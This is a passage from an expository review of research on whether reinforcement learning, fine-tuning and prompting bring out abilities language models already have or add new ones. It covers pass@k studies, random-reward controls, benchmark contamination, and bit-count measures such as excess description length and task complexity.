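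Experiments on models with abilities deliberately hidden, removed or left out make it more plausible that the model that learned to reason from 1,000 examples already had the ability. They show that a few examples can restore a great deal of ability, while teaching absent knowledge can take millions of tokens. But those results come from other models and other tasks. The most direct check would be to give the same 1,000 examples to an otherwise identical model whose pretraining data contained no reasoning, though it is hard to see how anyone could remove all the reasoning from ordinary text.

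## When tests are used as training signals

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade a model's answers, and every benchmark includes one. A developer can therefore train a model with the same program that later tests it, in which case the model's score is partly a result of training with the test.

### From grader to reward

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual method, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the grader compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In programming, it runs the model's code on a set of checks. Either way, it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common algorithm called GRPO turns these marks into changes to the weights:

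1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The grader marks each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides the result by the standard deviation of the marks.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average marks become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average mark is 0.25, so each right answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts would produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

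The grader never gives the model a solution. Like the selector in repeated sampling, it only identifies which of the model's own attempts worked, but here its choices also change the model's weights. This training may do more than bring out what a model could already do, because repeated selection can take a learner far beyond its starting ability. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and learned to play Go better than any human through reinforcement learning alone.

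The training questions are usually different from the test questions, but often closely related. Many of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained on GSM8K and MATH, another collection of mathematics problems, and the tests included other questions from the same collections.

### Base models with many attempts

In 150 steps, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 questions from MATH, from 34.5% to 74.4% with one attempt per question. With 256 attempts, the score rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%, so the base model could already answer nearly every question correctly at least once.

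Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The researchers followed the same Qwen model through longer training on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems:

| Training steps | Practised questions, 1 attempt | Practised questions, 256 attempts | Unseen questions, 1 attempt | Unseen questions, 256 attempts |
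|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the number of questions it could solve at all. From step 150 to step 450, its one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the questions it had practised but by only 3 on unseen ones. Testing it on the practised questions would therefore have greatly overstated its progress.

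The lists of solved questions support the same conclusion. Of the 30 questions in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it was trained from solved 19 of those.

This method can detect new abilities when training adds them. In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled Qwen model stayed well ahead of its base model even with many attempts, so more attempts don't always let a base model catch up.

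These results are good evidence that most of the one-attempt gain came from greater reliability. The base models received no worked examples, and without them often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Part of the early gain may therefore have come from learning how to present an answer rather than from better mathematics.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 64% of the questions right if it had 1,024 attempts at each. Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses.

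Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had correctly answered 25 such questions, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five out of six did, leaving out one unclear case. Results on programming were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of checks by luck. But guessing matters most on AIME, where the sample was tiny.

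Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a question as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and correct reasoning. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. Another language model checked each solution several times, and the researchers confirmed some of its judgements by hand.

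The base model again caught up by the ordinary measure, but by the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is especially useful because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, the base model soon found sound solutions too, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

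Wen and colleagues also explain how a grader that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Let *a* be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, *b* the chance that unsound reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. On average, sound attempts score (1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) above this and unsound ones *p*(*a* − *b*) below it. If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1, sound attempts score 0.63 above the average and unsound ones 0.07 below it. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever *a* is greater than *b*.

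The argument holds only if *p* is above zero, because otherwise there is no sound reasoning to reward. It therefore explains how sound reasoning could become common, but not how it could first appear. The process is also slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of its correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning. A developer who looked only at the reward would have thought these questions were almost completely solved.

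Wen and colleagues' results weaken the claim that base models already have all the capabilities of the trained models, at least on hard problems. They don't overturn it, because the evidence comes mainly from one pair of models and a fallible automatic checker.

### Longer training

Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

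Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked this question by question. Four of the eight authors had also worked on ProRL. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, and got these results for the second version of the ProRL model:

| | Trained model solved it | Trained model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 questions | 175 questions |
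| Starting model did not | 48 questions | 793 questions |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but it no longer solved 175 that it had. Chance explains some of these changes, since even the same model would solve slightly different questions if sampled twice. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

The totals combine three different results. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where connected points must have different colours, the trained model solved 96% of questions in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model led by 40% to 30%. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring puzzle,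 the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. That is evidence that training extended the model's abilities, though even more attempts might have closed the gap.

Some of the apparent losses may reflect fewer lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues found that training made the model's final answers less varied, so it makes fewer different guesses over many attempts. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts, the starting model reached 93.3% and the first ProRL model reached 83.3%. Random guessing would get more than 99.9% with that many attempts, so this comparison is almost no evidence of a difference in mathematical ability. The losses on tasks with harder-to-guess answers are more convincing.

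Longer training doesn't seem to extend a model's abilities indefinitely. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL's performance levelled off or began to fall after thousands of steps.

### New skills from old ones

If a base model can already solve most of an experiment's tasks given enough attempts, training has little room to add anything. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore invented tasks whose difficulty they could control. They first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in a row. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* repeats its last letter, *g*(*f*(abc)) is cbaa.

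The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen combined, and could then combine more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. The model therefore seems to have learned a general skill of combining operations from the reward, although it already knew the operations themselves.

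According to Yuan and colleagues, the training has to include combinations of functions. A model they rewarded only for single functions got very good at those but failed to combine them. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had practised but struggled with problems that required two of those skills together. Their scores mostly stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

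Yet Wang and colleagues got models to combine steps by training them on single steps alone. They used invented systems of algebra, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube, and tested the models on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a base model had failed 128 times, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%.

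Wang and colleagues attribute this to improvements on single steps multiplying over a whole problem. The success rate on whole problems did correlate with the product of the success rates on their steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. But Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some steps they had done well before.

These results may differ because the problems require different kinds of combination. Wang and colleagues' problems repeat one operation, so a model that performs it accurately only has to keep repeating it. Yuan and colleagues' problems, and many in OMEGA, require a model to coordinate different operations. If this explains the difference, practice on single steps is enough only when the model can already combine them.

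Other recent work supports training on combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems reached 69% accuracy on three-part ones, compared with 40% after training on the original single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78% compared with 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations, although some arrangements remained hard.

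Combining known steps is different from finding a new method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small Qwen model knew for an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers fine-tuned one version to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method at random. All three scored about 80% on short problems.

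Each model then received reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, but the model with both methods learned which one to use for each type of problem and reached at least 95%. Neither single-method model invented the method missing from its examples. Three models with the same starting score therefore gained very different amounts from the same rewards, because they had already learned different methods.

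Together, these studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it previously could not in practice. The evidence that reinforcement learning produces entirely new methods in language models is much weaker.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

Researchers can test how much a grader contributes to training by replacing its marks with random ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training with correct marks raised its MATH500 score by about 29 points, while training with random marks raised it by about 21.

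Random marks can't teach mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever mathematical ability the gain required. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm that limits how much any one update can change the model. With random marks, clipping tends to strengthen habits that are already common. This Qwen model often reasoned by writing computer code, which worked well for it, and it did so more often as training went on. Random marks mostly didn't help Llama and OLMo models, which didn't share that useful habit.

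Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct marks improved its performance consistently, while training with random marks did not. Wen and colleagues also warn that their base model may have seen some of the older benchmarks during pretraining, which nobody can check without knowing its training data.

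Both explanations could be partly right, since training may strengthen a useful habit and also make memorised answers easier to recall. Either way, the random rewards elicited something the model already had. If that was a memory of the answers, the higher score is not evidence of mathematical ability. The same problem affects the comparison between base and trained models, because a base model that has memorised a benchmark will do very well on it with 256 attempts. Experiments with reinforcement learning therefore need new questions as well as a random-reward control.

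### Training as reweighting

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that whether a training technique creates an ability doesn't depend on its name. Fine-tuning can teach a model the methods of a stronger one, while reinforcement learning may only make a model's existing answers more frequent.

They start with a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the ideal result of this training is:

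q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here *q*(*y*) is the new probability, and the constant *Z* makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the rewards change the model more. The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so an answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one with a probability of 0.999. The wrong answer starts out 999 times as likely. The correct one overtakes it when its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the natural logarithm of 999, which is about 6.9:

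| Reward advantage divided by β | New probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 6.9 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 10 | 96% |

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the model's share of correct answers from 13% to 96%. On a benchmark, this would look as if the model had suddenly gained an ability, even though training had only changed how often it gave each of two answers that it could already give.

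The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. With a β of 0.05, it would raise an answer's probability from one in a million to more than 99%. But a model that writes eight answers per question would almost never produce that answer, so the grader would have no chance to reward it. The result of training therefore also depends on which answers the model happens to produce.

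For this reason, Li and Liu base their distinction on a model's accessible support, the behaviours within its practical reach on a finite budget. They count training as elicitation if it makes these behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it adds to them. They distinguish four situations:

- Demonstration-covered elicitation. The model already behaves in the desired way fairly reliably, and the training examples or preferences cover that behaviour well. Training makes it steadier, as when a model learns to keep to a format.
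- Tail reweighting. The model rarely produces the behaviour, but it turns up in a large enough sample. Rewards can make it common, as they did with graph colouring.
- Barrier-crossing discovery. Success depends on a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Training needs help from something that changes how the model searches, such as marks for partial progress, tools, or a program that keeps promising attempts.
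- Unsupported behaviour. Neither the examples nor the model's own attempts ever reach the behaviour. The model needs new information or a different kind of training.

The boundary between elicitation and creation depends on how many times a researcher samples the model. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts and is almost certain to appear in 10,000. If training makes that answer common, a researcher who made 100 attempts will probably call this creation, while one who made 10,000 will call it elicitation, even though they may agree on every fact about the model. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the grader and the computing budget.

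Wang and colleagues' claim that training created new abilities therefore depends on their limit of 128 attempts. With 2,000 attempts, some of their newly solvable problems might have counted as solvable from the start. Distillation can add much more, because a stronger model supplies solutions that the student model might not find in any realistic number of attempts.

Li and Liu's distinction is useful as long as researchers state the budget, but it doesn't measure how much training contributed. A small improvement in each step can make a long problem solvable within the budget, so training can count as creation under this definition even when it added little new.

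### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark can shape a model without serving as a reward. Developers know which tests customers and journalists will look at, and they can choose training data that resembles those tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test questions, which is cheating. A developer who adds thousands of school mathematics problems to the training data may just want the model to be good at school mathematics.

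The practice still makes scores hard to compare. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined more than 50 base models. With the same pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones, so developers seemed to have found much better ways to train models.

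The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same multiple-choice questions before testing it on MMLU, and on the same mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, so the newer models' advantage essentially disappeared. The newer models had most likely already had this kind of practice.

The correction also changed the results for abilities that had seemed to emerge at a particular model size. As models got more practice on the test task, smaller ones began to score above chance, and the apparent jump gradually disappeared. Some of those models had probably been unfamiliar with the type of question, although the practice may also have taught them part of what the test measures.

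Fine-tuning all models alike makes a comparison fairer but doesn't settle whether the practice revealed the ability or taught it. It also requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models, and enough examples that it no longer matters how much practice each model had before. This correction is appropriate for a researcher who wants to know which pretraining method works better. For someone choosing a model to use as it is, the uncorrected scores are more useful, ideally on new questions, because any practice the developer has already provided is part of what they are getting.

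## Measuring how much information a test adds

An ability can be "already in" a model in a sense so weak that it hardly matters. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) started with an image-recognition network whose 69 million weights were random, so it had learned nothing. They removed 70% of its connections and left the remaining weights unchanged. The reduced network correctly classified 73.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, the same score as a conventionally trained network of about the reduced network's size.

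The researchers gave each connection a score, kept the top 30% in each layer, and adjusted the scores using labelled photographs. They also explain why a good selection should exist if the network is large enough. Suppose any one selection has a one-in-a-billion chance of working. Among ten billion independent selections, the chance that none works is about 0.005%, and a large network has far more possible selections than that. The network contains a good selection in the sense that one exists among all these possibilities.

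The random weights held no information about photographs, so the network's information about them must have come from selecting which connections to keep. A random network that keeps all its connections gives random answers. Choosing 30% of 69 million connections can encode up to 61 million bits, or about 7.6 megabytes, which is more than enough for the information learned from the labelled photographs.

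Random language models give similar results. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation system by reusing a single layer of random weights, selecting different connections from it for each layer of the system. With a pretrained layer for representing words, the system reached 98% of the score of a small trained transformer. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), researchers trained only the layers that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens. With the layers in between left random, the models reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, including a form of addition.

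Prompts can supply an ability too. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer can compute anything that a computer can, if it gets the right prompt. They designed the transformer to follow very simple instructions, such as "write a 0", "move one place left" and "jump to another instruction if this symbol is 1". The prompt lists the instructions for a particular function, and the transformer carries them out in written steps. Because one finite prompt works for infinitely many inputs, it must contain more than a list of answers. It contains the whole method, which the transformer can carry out without already containing it.

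Some of this doesn't require a specially designed transformer. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that prompts can make a completely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby examples.

Harding and Sharadin credit a model with whatever it can do under at least one good set of conditions, so their analysis would seem to give Qiu and colleagues' transformer every computable ability. To avoid this result, several groups have tried to measure how much information the training or the prompt supplies. If a model needs only a few bits from either to do a very complicated task, most of the ability must have come from the model.

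### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues' measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much reusable information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning examples. The researchers record the model's loss on each example just before training on it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits. A loss of 2 bits therefore means a probability of 25%, and a loss of 0.1 bits means about 93%. After training, the researchers measure the finished model's average loss on new examples, *L*. For *n* training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ:

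EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

The sum of the losses is the length of a message like the one Alice sends Bob in description-length probing. Subtracting *nL* removes the length the trained model would still need to encode the same number of new labels.

Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and both go from a loss of 2.0 bits to a loss of 0.1:

| | Fast model | Slow model |
|---|---|---|
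| Loss on successive examples | 2.0, 0.5, then 0.1 throughout | Falls in a straight line from 2.0 to 0.1 |
| EDL after 10 examples | 2.3 bits | About 1 bit |
| EDL after 100 examples | 2.3 bits | 95 bits |
| EDL per example, after 10 | 0.23 bits | About 0.1 bits |
| EDL per example, after 100 | 0.023 bits | 0.95 bits |

The fast model's loss exceeds 0.1 bits on only two examples, by 1.9 and 0.4 bits, for a total of 2.3 bits. The slow model's loss exceeds 0.1 bits by an average of 0.95 bits over 100 examples, for a total of 95 bits. The two models perform equally well before training and equally well after it, but the fast model looks like elicitation and the slow one like teaching. After absorbing 2.3 bits, the fast model saves 1.9 bits on every later question, or 1,900 bits over 1,000 questions.

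The comparison has to be between models that have reached the same performance. After only 10 examples, the slow model has hardly learned anything and its loss is still about 1.8, so it has absorbed less than the fast one. Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. They expect it to fall steadily in elicitation and to rise at first in teaching.

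The amount of information added can rise when a task has many separate parts. If there are 50 parts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all. As the model gets closer to seeing every part, the examples it has already seen help on more of the test.

A low EDL can mean that a model has learned nothing, so it isn't a sign of elicitation by itself. Suppose every example has one of four labels, chosen at random. A model that gives each label equal probability has a loss of 2 bits throughout training, so its EDL is about zero, but training has neither taught it anything nor elicited an existing capability. Memorising the training labels wouldn't help it predict new ones, and if it made those predictions worse, EDL could be negative. Random labels are a useful control because a clearly positive EDL on them would mean that something was wrong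 with the measurement.

Sometimes a single solved example is enough to show a model which of several familiar tasks to do. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of answer the tester wants. If the model assigns equal probability to 16 tasks, and each would give a different answer to the example question, the right answer takes log₂ 16, or 4, bits to specify and rules out the other 15 tasks.

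Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label can remove far more than one bit of uncertainty about which rule applies. This can happen when the label is very surprising, but then the loss on that label is just as large. On average, a yes-or-no label can't give an ideal reasoner more than one bit. When one example is enough to bring out an ability, it seems more likely that the model had few alternatives to choose between, or that the example contained a long answer.

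Learning the format of an answer can be mistaken for elicitation. If every training answer begins "The answer is", even a model that can't do the task will learn those words quickly, and its loss will drop. EDL per example falls at first and may rise later, when the model starts to learn the task itself. A tester who stopped early would see the pattern of elicitation in a model that lacked the ability. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

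EDL on a broad test can also hide a large improvement on a rare kind of question. If training saves 5 bits on 1% of the test questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is 0.05 bits. A tester who is worried about one dangerous topic should therefore measure EDL on questions about that topic.

### Teaching a skill in advance

*Bits That Count* reports the experiments behind the claim that elicitation takes much less information than teaching. The experiments covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, in models with about 1 to 14 billion weights.

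The best evidence comes from changing what a model knows before the measurement. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching models a skill in advance, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, turned a later teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is more convincing than comparing easy and hard tasks because the researchers controlled whether the model had the skill. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, so it wasn't just measuring the amount of training.

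They also found a difference between elicitation and teaching when they trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the rest of the model alone. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when the model had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation, and more than about 1 bit per trained weight in teaching.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that whole models could store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which is not far from the teaching figure. The elicitation figure is harder to explain, because a weight should have the same capacity whatever its purpose. Donoway and colleagues say the reasons for both thresholds are still unknown.

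### Training a handful of numbers

A simpler way to limit what training can add is to let it change very few weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 study, training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of it. The researchers picked the weights at random, so the selection contained no information about the task, unlike Ramanujan and colleagues' selection of connections. If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 of them can hold at most 200 bytes.

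*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which needs even fewer trained parameters. It prepares a set of partly random changes to the model's layers and trains only a few numbers that control how strongly to apply each change. With 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

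The model had access to far more information than the 208 bits that the 13 numbers can hold. It made four attempts at each of about 7,500 problems and went through the problems three times, so the grader marked about 90,000 answers right or wrong, and each mark was worth at most one bit. Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better partly because its marks show only whether an answer is right. A worked solution also contains many irrelevant details, such as the choice of words, and nothing in it separates them from the details that matter.

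The size of the improvement depends on how the original model was tested. In a second set of experiments, with harder training problems and a baseline taken from another study, the original model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks still rose substantially, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training the whole model.

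Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. This explanation fits the result well, since 208 bits can hold very little new knowledge of arithmetic. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five.

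Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tried the method on ten models. Reinforcement learning with up to four trained numbers improved Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek base models by at most 1.9 points. The Qwen2.5-7B base model gained 6.9 points on MATH500 with four numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an adapter of 81 million weights. Its Instruct version gained only 2.9 points even with a large adapter, whereas Morris and colleagues raised an Instruct model's MATH500 score by 10 points with 13 numbers. Differences in prompts and answer lengths may explain the discrepancy.

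The dramatic results with a handful of numbers therefore come mostly from Qwen models. The other models may still have hidden mathematical ability, which a few partly random changes could easily fail to bring out.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that fine-tuning mostly reveals what a model already knows. As Zhou and colleagues stated it in 2023, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. They supported this by turning a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. Other researchers pointed out that changing a small number of weights, or just writing a good prompt, can be enough.

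Critics replied that performance often keeps improving with many more examples, so a few examples can't have brought out everything. The dispute was hard to settle because nobody had defined "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, and because it was unclear how to compare 1,000 examples with a thousand weights or a page of instructions.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert all of these into the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then define it again for programs that can use a particular model:

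- C(T, δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T.
- C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that has access to a model with weights θ.
- The information that the model contains about the task is C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

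The researchers searched for short programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of an adapter. They used the model to compress the prompts and examples, so text the model predicted well took up little space. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium ones and adapters for long ones.

Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph of uncompressed text) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations.

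Further improvement took much more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. The critics were therefore right that small amounts of training don't bring out everything, but a short program can still account for most of the gain, so whether adaptation is superficial depends on the target score.

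Counting the weights that training changes can greatly overestimate how much information it adds. Some researchers compressed the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For SmolLM3, that would still be about 3 billion bits. The GSM8K training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used was only about 30 million bits, and a program containing those examples and the training code can produce the same fine-tuned model from the pretrained one.

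Task complexity also handles the problem of random networks better. The adaptation methods achieved much less with random weights than with pretrained ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' best score on GSM8K was 1.1% from a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, compared with 67.6% from the pretrained model. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%.

A random model could still reach 67.6% with a long enough program, because the program could contain a copy of the trained model's weights. Under this definition, the random and trained models differ in the length of the program they need, so the ability doesn't have to be completely absent from the random network.

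Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while program size made little difference to the post-trained version beyond 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that post-training made existing knowledge easier to reach. But the post-training data included the training sets for both GSM8K and the instruction test, so it could also have added knowledge. In either case, the information would now be in the weights, so a later program wouldn't have to supply it.

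### Where a small number of bits can mislead

Nobody can calculate task complexity exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Researchers can find a short program but can't rule out a shorter one. The 4,358-bit program proves that Olmo3-32B needed no more than 4,358 bits, while SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes may only mean that the researchers missed a better method. The experiments that count trained weights have the same limitation. A low count is therefore much better evidence that a capability was elicited than a high count is that it was taught.

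EDL doesn't have this problem, since anyone can compute it from a training run, but it depends heavily on how the tester trains the model. If the tester adjusts the weights too cautiously, even a model that already has an ability may improve slowly and seem to need many bits. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained only two numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, its MATH500 score rose 2.2 points with reinforcement learning and 7.1 points with a search that tried different values and used their scores to choose which ones to try next. The number of bits available was the same for both methods. Testers who compare two models should therefore train them in the same way, and should try several methods before concluding that an ability is absent.

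There is also no natural boundary between a small amount of information and a large one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and score instead of choosing a cut-off. This is similar to stating a budget for accessible support, but in bits instead of attempts. Compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining, 545 bytes is small, but it is enough for a fairly detailed set of instructions.

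An update of only 208 bits could hold the answer key to 104 four-option questions. A tiny update is therefore informative only if the tester uses new questions, and enough of them that the update couldn't contain the answers.

A low bit count can also mislead when a short program can solve the task without the model. A few lines of code can multiply numbers of any length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used Python, where multiplying two numbers takes a single symbol, and they don't count the language or its libraries as part of a program's length. If a 500-bit program makes a model multiply perfectly, the program may be doing all the multiplication itself.

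By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, a model can't contain more information about a task than the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model. For multiplication, that length is tiny, so a low count with the model can't reveal much. GSM8K is a better case, because its questions are in ordinary English and nobody knows a short program that can answer them without a language model. But the researchers acknowledge that the length of the shortest program that does a task without a model is very hard to estimate, so they can't calculate how much information a model contains about GSM8K.

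EDL can give the opposite result for multiplication, because a network may need a great many examples to work out the method, however short the method is in code. This is why teaching models multiplication in advance could make such a large difference in Donoway and colleagues' experiments. Task complexity measures how briefly someone could describe a solution, while EDL measures how much information a particular training process has to extract from the data. A tester who reports only one could draw the wrong conclusion about an ability whose rule is simple but hard to learn.

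A few bits of instructions can start a large amount of computation. The rules of Go and a program for learning from self-play, like the one that trained AlphaGo Zero, are very short compared with the network's final weights. Running that program on an untrained network would add few bits but create the ability to play Go. This could look like elicitation if judged by the information measures alone, because they measure the length of the instructions and not the computation needed to carry them out.

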